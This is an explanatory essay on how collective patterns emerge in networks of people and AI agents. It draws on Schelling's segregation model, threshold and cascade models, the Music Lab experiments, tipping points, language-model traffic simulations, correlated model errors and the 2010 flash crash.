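# Emergent behaviour in large networks of people and AI agents

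## What does it mean for behaviour to emerge from a network?

Emergent behaviour is a system-wide pattern that arises from interaction among the system's parts and that no part shows alone. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Physicists, biologists and economists have studied such patterns for decades. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence too, because large numbers of AI programs trade, post, edit and write to one another, often alongside people. A population of these programs can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal.

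The best-known small example comes from economics. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) puts 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line, each symbol standing for a person from one of two groups. A person's neighbours are the four nearest people on either side, and everyone is content if at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group. Discontented people take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest spot that meets this demand and squeezing in between the two people there. Nobody tries to guess what the others will do.

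Here are the first thirteen places on the line before anyone has moved, and again after three moves:

`0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + +`

`0 0 0 0 0 + + + + 0 0 + +`

The star in second place has only five neighbours because it is near the end of the line, and just one of them is a star. This person moves past six others to a spot between the eighth and the ninth, where four of the eight neighbours are stars. The stars from sixth and seventh place then move in alongside. Each of the three has moved only to the nearest spot where half the neighbours are stars, and the left end of the line is already a run of five zeros followed by a run of four stars.

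At the start, 26 of the 70 people were discontented. Their moves made eight others discontented, who then moved too, and after this second round everyone was content. The line now consisted of six solid blocks, averaging about twelve people each. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours came from the same group, and thirty people had no neighbours from the other group. Nobody needed this much separation to be content, since a line in which the two groups alternated would also have satisfied everyone.

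Schelling also played the game on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns with about a third of the squares empty. Here a person's neighbours were the people on the surrounding squares, up to eight of them, and a discontented person moved to the nearest vacant square that met their demand. In the random starting position, zeros had 53% zeros among their neighbours, and stars had 46% stars. In one of the final positions, the shares were five-sixths and four-fifths. But when people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, segregation was slight. Schelling did all this by hand and warned that the samples were too small for serious generalisation. Pancs and Vriend (2003) later showed that segregation follows even when every individual strictly prefers perfect integration, provided each one keeps moving to the best available place.

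People's motives also cannot be inferred from the result alone. In another of Schelling's runs, people wanted three neighbours of their own group in the eight surrounding squares and did not care whether the other squares were empty or held the other group. The board ended up about as segregated as when everyone had insisted on half, so an observer with only the final map could not tell which rule had produced it.

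Schelling's model shows that mild preferences and local moves are enough to produce a pattern that nobody wants, so the pattern alone is no evidence that anyone wanted it. The model is not a history of American cities. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and the notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) states more bluntly that the model has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

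### Rules, scale and simulation

A system may need to be studied as a whole even when its parts obey known rules. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world.

One of Anderson's examples is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen moves through to the other side and back about thirty billion times a second, so over any longer period the molecule points neither way on average, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule, with some forty atoms, never flips. The same laws govern all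 these molecules, but a lasting orientation appears only as they get larger, and describing it takes new concepts. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone did.

Anderson doubted that there was a useful parallel between molecules and cultures, beyond the general point that taking a system apart can be fruitful while building it up from its parts is "all but impossible". That doubt is fair, and claims about societies should not rest on the authority of physics, but the general point is the one that matters for networks.

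*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a more exact definition of emergence. In a system whose parts change state according to some rule, called the microdynamic, a large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions (the starting position and any disturbance from outside), but only by simulation. This means applying the rule step by step to see what happens, because no formula gives the result directly.

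Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of them were. Under these rules, a five-cell figure known as the R pentomino spreads rapidly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

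Bedau concedes that there is no proof that this case lacks a shortcut, so the claim rests on experience with the game. Bedau also points out that weakly emergent behaviour can have its own laws. For example, one can run the game from many random starting positions to estimate the probability that a glider, a small travelling shape, soon appears. Weak emergence therefore makes a single case hard to foresee but still allows reliable statistics over many cases.

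Schelling's line fits the definition reasonably well. A little thought shows that blocks of five would satisfy everyone, but it was by making the moves that Schelling learned they tend to produce blocks of about twelve. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would also require the large-scale state to be compressible, so that a description of it can be much shorter than a list of all the parts. The line meets this condition too, since "six blocks of about twelve" is much shorter than a list of seventy positions.

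Weak emergence has to be defined more loosely for people, since no one can write down the exact rules that govern a person's behaviour. A pattern in a human network is weakly emergent if it follows from the members and their rules of behaviour, but can in practice be found only by running or simulating the system. Strong emergence would add a power of the whole over its parts that does not come from the parts' activity, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic". We don't need it to explain networks of people and programs, because every influence in them travels through a particular message, trade or move. An emergent pattern also does not make the group an agent, and whether a group acts as a unit has to be measured separately.

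### Emergence is not surprise

People often call a result emergent because it surprised them. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) makes this surprise part of a test. A designer describes a system's local interactions in one vocabulary, and an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behaviour in another. The system counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Ronald and Sipper write that emergence "subsides" as engineers gain years of experience with a process.

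Bedau's definition does not depend on an observer. Even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to simulate the R pentomino to derive its outcome, whether or not it had seen that outcome before. This is a better way to define emergence in networks than by surprise, because emergence is a relation between parts and whole, whereas surprise depends on what somebody expected. Either can occur without the other. Schelling's blocks surprise nobody who has read the paper, but they are still emergent because they come from interaction and no single resident exhibits them. Similarly, a market crash would be just as emergent if economists understood every trade as it would be if it baffled them. A lone program with a typing error in its code, on the other hand, can astound its owner without interacting with anything.

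Ronald and Sipper's practical advice still holds despite the disagreement. They recommend that when designers cannot tell from a design how the finished product will behave, its testing should be stringently reviewed before anyone sells it.

### Networks and their members

A network is a set of members and the connections among them. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) applies the usual terms to mixed groups of people and AI, where the nodes are the interacting agents and the links are the relationships between them. A node's degree is the number of its contacts. A hub is a node with far more contacts than most, such as a celebrity's account on a social network. The topology is the pattern of who is connected to whom. On Schelling's line, most people have degree eight, the few nearest the ends have between four and seven, and there are no hubs. When somebody moves,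 the topology changes. Many theories leave out topology and assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

The newest kind of member is the language-model agent. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. It becomes an agent when other software carries out actions it chooses, such as sending a message, running a search or placing an order, and returns the results to it as text. Two agents are linked when one reads output from the other.

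Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write this loop down for *n* agents. Let *hᵢ* be the internal state of agent *i*, *eᵢ* what it observes of its surroundings, and *dᵢ* what reaches it from the others. Each step then has two parts:

(*d*₁, …, *dₙ*) = *φ*(*h*₁, …, *hₙ*)

new *hᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*eᵢ*, *dᵢ*)

The function *φ* determines what each agent receives, given the states of all the agents, and *fᵢ* determines how agent *i* responds. Repeatedly applying the two lines simulates the system in Bedau's sense. The usual safety test examines one agent by itself, so it tests *fᵢ* but not *φ*, which contains the topology.

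Ferrarotti and colleagues argue for a research programme, and their equations are a framework that measurements don't yet support. Their main argument is that older theory fits language-model agents badly. Researchers used to study learning in groups with programs that started out knowing nothing, while a language-model agent starts with a great deal of knowledge about social life, learned from human writing, and then adapts to what others in the group send it. The group's behaviour depends on both that knowledge and the adaptation.

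In AI research, "emergent" also describes abilities that appear in a single model as developers make it larger. Emergence in a network instead comes from interaction among many agents, and it can occur even when every agent is simple and does not change.

### People and machines together

The central claim of *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) is that nobody can deduce the collective outcomes of a network of people and machines from the behaviour of the people alone or of the machines alone. The journal version, *A new sociology of humans and machines*, repeats this claim. Tsvetkova and colleagues also distinguish several ways in which adding machines changes the outcome.

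Machines can change a group's behaviour in three ways. First, they act differently from people, so a group with tireless and inflexible members will behave differently from one without them, even if nobody notices the machines. Second, they change the interactions within the group. People cooperate less when they know that their partner is a program, and programs also interact with each other, which cannot happen in a purely human group. Third, machines indirectly affect how people behave. People can treat one another differently when they merely suspect that machines are present, and in some market experiments human traders behaved more rationally when algorithms were trading alongside them.

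Part of the review's central claim is close to a matter of logic, because studies of only people or only machines contain no data on how the two react to each other. How large the resulting errors are is an empirical question, and the review addresses it with a survey of selected examples. Most of the machines in these examples are simple, such as scripts that repair Wikipedia pages or accounts that repost messages, and few use sophisticated machine learning. The review makes a strong case for studying mixed groups directly, but it can't be used to predict how a group with many language-model agents will behave.

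Such agents differ from human members in a few ways that affect how a network behaves, and one of them is speed. A language-model agent is much slower than a trading algorithm, but it can still answer hundreds of messages while a person reads one. Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that people may be too slow to correct a machine's error before it spreads.

Many AI agents may also be copies of one model. Schelling gave everyone in a group the same preferences to keep his model simple. That is unrealistic for people, but it is nearly true of AI agents when thousands of them run on the same model. Trading algorithms offer some evidence of the consequences. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that most of these algorithms react alike to the same public information, so their actions are more closely correlated than those of human traders. This generally makes prices more accurate, but it can also set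 off a cascade, in which each action prompts others. Those algorithms came from competing firms, so copies of one language model might act even more alike, though different instructions, different memories and the randomness in each reply will make them differ to some degree.

The last difference makes agents easier to study than people. A researcher who wants to know how someone reacts when three of their eight contacts have adopted a new habit can ask only once or twice before the person's memory of earlier questions affects the answer. With a language model, the researcher can restore exactly the same starting text and ask a thousand times, then do the same for four contacts and for five. The result is the agent's response function, which is the probability that it acts given what its contacts have done. Nobody has had so complete a record for a human being. The function holds only for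 the model version and wording that the researcher tested, and in the two equations it gives *fᵢ* but not *φ*.

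## How do local reactions add up to outcomes nobody chose?

An agent's response function describes how it reacts to its contacts, but not what a thousand such agents will do together, because each reaction changes what the others are reacting to. Five mechanisms account for much of what happens in networks of people and machines: thresholds, cumulative advantage, critical mass, delayed reaction and correlated responses. They often operate together, but each has its own rule, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

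### Thresholds

A threshold is the number or share of others who must act before a given person does. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter used riots as the main example. Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. People differ in how much safety they want, so they have different thresholds.

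In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks but nobody joins, so the riot ends there. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

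The general rule fits on one line:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The sudden jump can also happen when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of running evenly from 0 to 99. If the average threshold is 25% and the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the share of rioters rises from 1.9% and stops at about 4%. If the standard deviation is 13 points, the share starts at 2.7% and reaches only 11.8% by the seventh step, but the next four steps take it to 15.5%, 23.3%, 44.8% and 93.6%, and then practically everyone joins. Granovetter put the change between these two outcomes at a standard deviation of about 12.2 points and found no obvious sociological reason for it. Someone watching only the first few steps would have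 had little warning that the two crowds would end so differently.

Chance alone can produce such differences. Granovetter imagines a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds have nobody who will start a riot, and another 14% have one instigator but nobody willing to go second. So about half of the crowds from the same city would produce a single rioter or none. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) also point out that a group that badly wants to act can remain stuck waiting for someone to start, while a less eager group with evenly spread thresholds all joins in.

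In the basic model, each person gives equal weight to everyone else's behaviour. Granovetter also tried a version in which friends count twice as much as strangers. A person with a threshold of 50% might see 48 rioters among 100 people. If 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. But friendship did not always help a riot spread. In simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result with friendships included was a single rioter.

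Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, went further and let members see only their own contacts. Each member acts once the share of its contacts who have acted reaches its threshold, and it never goes back. At the start a single member acts. A contact of that member who has *k* contacts in all sees a share of 1/*k* acting, and follows only if its threshold is 1/*k* or lower. Watts calls such members vulnerable. A cascade can spread from one member through a large part of a very large random network if

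Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ* *pₖ* > *z*

where

- *k* is a number of contacts, and Σ adds up the terms for every possible *k*;
- *pₖ* is the share of members who have exactly *k* contacts;
- *ρₖ* is the probability that a member with *k* contacts is vulnerable;
- *z* is the average number of contacts.

Dividing both sides by *z* makes the condition easier to understand. A random link leads to a member with *k* contacts with probability *k pₖ*/*z*, because well-connected members have more links. That member is vulnerable with probability *ρₖ*, and if it acts, it exposes its *k* − 1 other contacts. So the condition is met when each exposed contact exposes, on average, more than one other. An epidemic grows under the same condition, when each patient infects more than one person on average.

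Suppose everyone's threshold is 18% and links are random. Members with up to five contacts are vulnerable, since one-fifth is 20%, but members with six are not, since one-sixth is less than 17%. The left side divided by *z* then works out as follows:

| Average number of contacts | Further contacts exposed per exposed contact | Can one member start a global cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
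| 3 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.3 | No |

According to the formula, cascades can occur when members have an average of between just over one and about 5.8 contacts. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 members and found a similar range.

Cascades stop early in both very sparse and very dense networks, but for different reasons. In a very sparse network, nearly everyone would respond to a single contact, but the members are split into small, separate clusters, so the cascade runs out of people to reach. In a very dense network, the members are well connected, but each has so many contacts that hardly anyone responds to just one.

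The dense end is more worrying. Just below the upper limit, almost every shock dies out, but the rare one that spreads reaches nearly the whole network. Watts saw this happen once in a set of 1,000 trials with 1,000 members. The network would have looked safe on most other occasions, and nothing about the shock itself distinguished it beforehand.

Watts's networks are random and lack the tight circles of friends found in real ones, and Watts had no data on the sizes of real cascades to test the model against. The cascade condition is therefore best treated as an explanation of why adding connections can at first help a cascade and then stop it. Researchers can test it more easily with language-model agents, because they can measure the agents' thresholds directly.

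### Cumulative advantage

With cumulative advantage, whatever people have already chosen becomes more likely to be chosen again. If two equally good songs each start with one download, and each visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far, the first two visitors are equally likely to choose the first song zero, one or two times. After 100 visitors, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so one song gets at least 75 of the 100 choices about half the time. If visitors ignored the counts and tossed a coin, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million runs.

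A real music market runs only once, so nobody can see which other songs might have become hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by running several copies of a market at the same time. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults from the United States. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and then choose whether to download it.

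A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero. Two successive experiments had 7,149 and 7,192 participants, so each world had about 700 visitors and the group without counts about 1,400. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

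The experimenters measured a song's success by its market share *m*, the fraction of all downloads in that world. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which with *S* songs is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*| / 2*S*

It is 0 if all songs have the same share and approaches 1 if one song has everything. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in each song's market share across all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged the results across all songs. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 4% in another contributes six percentage points for that pair. They had made the group that saw no counts twice as large so that they could randomly split it into two halves, which they did 1,000 times to get a comparable figure.

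In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the market without counts, and success was less predictable. Songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did badly, and those that did worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to predict hits partly because the songs and the audience don't determine the outcome in advance, so knowing more about either would not remove the uncertainty.

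The comparison between the worlds and the independent listeners is strong, because chance alone decided who saw the counts. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, and the experimenters attribute this to the stronger signal from ranking the songs. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, though, because the mix of participants also changed, from 36% female in the first to 74% in the second. Two of the experimenters later repeated the study with a very different group of people and got similar results.

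A further experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

The ranked column is also a small example of a human-machine network. A simple sorting program showed people the result of earlier choices, and their new choices changed what it showed the next visitor. The program had no built-in preference for any band, but it helped the bands that got an early lead by luck.

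### Critical mass

A population can also abandon an option it has settled on because a few members refuse to go along. A committed minority is a set of members who always promote one option. The critical mass is the smallest such minority that overturns the population's choice.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used a naming game to look for this number. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and both players typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. Anyone in a group could be paired with anyone else.

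Every group quickly agreed on a name. The experimenters then brought in confederates who always used a different one. In each of five trials, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of another. All five smaller minorities failed, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. All five larger minorities won over a majority. When the minority was 25% to 27%, 72% to 100% of players adopted the new name. In one trial, the failed minority and the successful one differed by a single person.

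A quarter of the players can get the rest to adopt a new name if they always use it, because some of the others will meet it unusually often by chance. In the researchers' model, people remember their last 12 or so encounters and choose the name that has been most useful in them. On average, three of those 12 are with the committed quarter, which isn't enough to make anyone switch. But at any moment, about 1.4% of the others will by chance have met the new name seven times or more. They switch, so the next players meet it more often.

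The tipping point can be worked out approximately. Let *C* be the committed share, *a* the share of all players who are using the new name, and *h*(*a*) the probability that the new name wins a majority among 12 random encounters, with a coin toss to settle ties. Then

new *a* = *C* + (1 − *C*) *h*(*a*)

When *C* is 20%, repeating this step raises *a* to about 21%, where it stops. When *C* is 25%, *a* passes 30% and keeps rising until everyone has switched. The outcome changes when *C* reaches 24.2%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues report for simulations of large populations.

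The evidence for a tipping point in this game is good, but the 25% figure doesn't apply to every social setting. The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. In the model, the critical mass grows with the length of people's memories, though it stays well below half even when they remember over 100 encounters. Earlier simulations with other rules put it at 10%, while studies of women in corporate and political roles suggested 30% or even 40%. Players in the game had no reason to keep the established name except the money it earned them. Centola and colleagues calculate that if people were biased towards the old convention, the minority would need to be only slightly larger, but the experiment didn't test this.

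Software changes who can assemble such a minority. The researchers already had in mind governments that place paid commenters on social media. A program that never changes its position is much cheaper than a paid commenter, and one operator can run many. Populations of language-model agents also have their own critical masses. The tipping point depends on memory, which the agents' developers partly set by deciding how many past encounters each agent can see.

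### Delayed reaction

The three mechanisms described so far depend on members copying or joining others, but a traffic jam only requires drivers to adjust slightly late to the car in front.

Suppose one driver slows down slightly. The next driver notices a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to brake a bit harder to restore it. If each driver's dip in speed is 10% larger than the one ahead, a dip of 1 km/h grows to about 8 km/h after 22 cars. After 36 cars it exceeds 30 km/h, enough to stop a car travelling at that speed. If each dip is instead 10% smaller than the one ahead, the dip shrinks to about 0.1 km/h after 22 cars, and nobody notices. No driver does anything unusual in either case. The outcome depends on whether the ratio of each dip to the one ahead is above or below one, and this ratio tends to rise when cars are close together, because drivers have less room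 to react gently.

In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a flat circular track 230 metres long. They told the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h and maintain a safe distance. The track had no junctions, narrow stretches or obstacles. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) describes how the cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed, but a jam formed by itself after roughly ten minutes. The jam then travelled backwards around the ring.

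Some of the same researchers later tested how many cars it takes to form a jam, using a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports sessions with between 10 and 40 identical cars, whose positions were recorded by a laser scanner. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer, and jams appeared with 28 or more. In one session, a jam of almost stationary cars travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on real expressways. With 28 to 30 cars, traffic sometimes jammed and sometimes flowed freely, so the number of cars did not by itself determine the outcome.

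On the first day, however, speeds did not become more uneven even with 40 cars on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to drivers' extreme caution and based their main analysis on the second day and a few warm-up runs. Leaving out the first day's data makes their estimate of the critical density less reliable. But that day's results suggest that a crowded road need not jam if people drive differently, which is the idea behind experiments with automated cars that damp these waves.

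Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put language-model drivers on a simulated copy of the 2008 ring. Every half second, the model GLM-4-Flash received each car's speed, the gap ahead and the last five seconds of data, and set how much the car sped up or slowed down. A conventional safety program intervened to prevent collisions. When the model controlled all 22 cars, stop-and-go waves formed and moved backwards at about 19 km/h, close to the speed measured with human drivers. The cars averaged 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.1. When a standard car-following program drove all the cars, they averaged 7.8 metres per second and their speeds hardly varied.

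Qi and Guan propose that the language-model fleet's unevenness comes from what they call sustained heterogeneity, in which copies of the model keep making different choices in nearly the same situation. Ten seconds into one run, for example, three neighbouring cars were all travelling at about 8.3 metres per second with gaps of five to five and a half metres. Two chose to slow down slightly, and the third chose to speed up. Such differences shrink the gaps until a car has to brake hard, and the braking spreads to the cars behind. Qi and Guan argue that this differs from the familiar instability. They gave the conventional program random noise, different settings for each car or a half-second delay, and they also tried another standard driving model. None of these versions was nearly as uneven as the language-model fleet; the closest had a standard deviation of 0.37.

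A minority of these drivers was enough. The other cars used the conventional program, and the results at the original density were:

| Language-model cars out of 22 | Runs | Runs that ended in congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |

With fewer cars on the ring, it took more language-model cars to cause a jam, about 9 out of 18 and 11 out of 14. With ten cars in total, no jam formed, however many of them were language-model cars.

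The waves are clear, but their proposed cause is less certain. One comparison varied the randomness of the language model's replies, and the others used conventional driving programs. None measured how strongly the language model responds to a closing gap. It may overcorrect, which would make these jams much more like ordinary ones. Two results fit this explanation. Reducing the randomness of the model's replies almost to nothing barely weakened the waves. And when the model did change speed, the change it requested averaged 1.2 metres per second within half a second, a stronger disturbance than the random noise in the comparisons. Qi and Guan acknowledge that they did not run the most direct test, which would force all the drivers to share one target speed. They also used a single small model, instructions in Chinese and simulated cars, and a ring twice as long was more stable at the same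 density. For these reasons, the figure of five cars in 22 cannot be taken as a limit for real roads.

The study shows that careful reasoning by each driver isn't enough to keep traffic stable. The jams formed even though the model wrote out its reasons before every choice, and those reasons regularly covered the car's speed, the gap to the next car and how fast that gap was closing.

### Correlated responses

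Copies of one model caused trouble on the ring by acting differently, but they can also cause it by acting alike. The more closely related individual mistakes are, the less they tend to cancel out in a large group.

Suppose *N* members each estimate the same quantity. Each member's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*, so their covariance is *rσ*². The variance of the average adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, and divides by *N*²:

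Var(average) = [*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rσ*²] / *N*² = *σ*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The second term in the last brackets shrinks as the group grows, but the first does not depend on *N*, so it sets a floor that adding members cannot lower.

For *N* = 10,000, the difference is large:

| Correlation between members | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent members |
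|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 0.0001 *σ*² | 1% of one member's | 10,000 |
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.1001 *σ*² | 32% of one member's | 10 |

Even a correlation that most people would call weak can make the average of ten thousand opinions no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. Averaging also does not remove a constant bias that everyone shares.

The same arithmetic applies to actions. Suppose 10,000 trading agents each buy or sell one share a day, with equal probability. If they decide independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 100 shares. With a correlation of *r* = 0.1 between agents, the standard deviation of the difference is about 3,160. This correlation could arise if all the agents followed the same piece of news on one day in ten and decided independently on the other nine. The imbalance would be 10,000 shares on news days but still about 100 on the others,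 so somebody who checked the agents for a week might well see nothing unusual.

When members of a network act alike only because they respond in the same way to the same thing, this isn't emergence in the strict sense, because they need not interact. But a shared response can set off the other mechanisms. Watts found that cascades started by a single member occur in a wider range of networks when thresholds vary, so a population of near-identical agents may resist one deviant member fairly well. But a signal that reaches all of them can move thousands at once without any chain of imitation.

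Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces and nothing unexpected goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own human assessor or a shared algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than either assessor. For a single firm, the algorithm is the better choice. But when both firms use it, both miss an excellent applicant whom it ranks too low, whereas a second, independent assessor might have spotted that person. In some cases, the two firms together end up with worse hires than if both had kept their assessors.

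This mathematical result shows what can happen, but how often it happens depends on how similar real systems are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. The 60% figure can't be used as *r* in the formula, but it rules out treating the models as independent.

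Models from the same company and with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that replaces half of its agents with another company's model may therefore reduce their shared errors much less than it expects.

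## What have trading, pricing and editing programs already done together?

Programs have traded, set prices and edited web pages alongside people for decades. Most followed rules far simpler than a language model's, and their owners usually understood each rule well. But the owners could not foresee how their rule would work once other people's programs reacted to it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

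On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained either movement. That September, staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report, which is part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

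The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000, and all trading in it took place on a single electronic exchange in Chicago. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, had a record of every trade and of the accounts on both sides. Together with the joint report, their paper gives this sequence, in Eastern time:

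| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual-fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:42 | The price, already falling, begins to drop steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders deal in over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
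| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the drop |

The selling program kept its sales at 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule was suited to a market where heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon, fast traders were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds, so the same contract could add to the volume many times. If this doubled the volume, the program's sales target doubled too, although nobody had become more willing to hold the contracts.

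The regular go-betweens could hold only a small share of the futures contracts the program sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, Kirilenko and colleagues identified those that bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small. The 16 busiest, which they call high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The rest, which they call market makers, never held more than 1,500. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000. Most of the contracts that the go-betweens did not hold went to traders who may have been selling shares at the same time to balance their purchases. Those sales would have spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

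Kirilenko and colleagues also used real trading data to estimate how the 16 fast accounts changed their holdings each second in response to recent price changes. This response function barely changed as the price collapsed. Only one of the effects of price shifted significantly, whereas the market makers' behaviour did change. The fast programs therefore need not have malfunctioned. They kept their holdings small, as on any other day, which shortly before the pause meant selling about 2,000 contracts into a falling market. However, a statistical test can miss a real change, and the data leave out orders that traders withdrew before anyone accepted them.

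Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Lower prices set off small investors' standing orders to sell, but there were hardly any buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices.

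### The dispute over its cause

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. CME Group, which owns the exchange, took the seller's side. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) reports that the program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of its selling came while the price was recovering.

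These figures are compatible with the joint report, but they don't rule out the program as a cause of the crash. Net sales are a better measure of selling pressure than share of volume, because fast traders can trade 27,000 contracts and end up holding only 200 more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, during the fall, the net sales of investors building up short positions exceeded the net purchases of those building up long positions by 33,944 contracts, close to the 35,000 that the program sold. The program was easily large enough to matter, but other sellers were active too, so this doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

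Five years later, US authorities also blamed a second trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked in London. They charged him with spoofing, placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply and demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted doing this on the day of the crash. The orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders. Sarao's program cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

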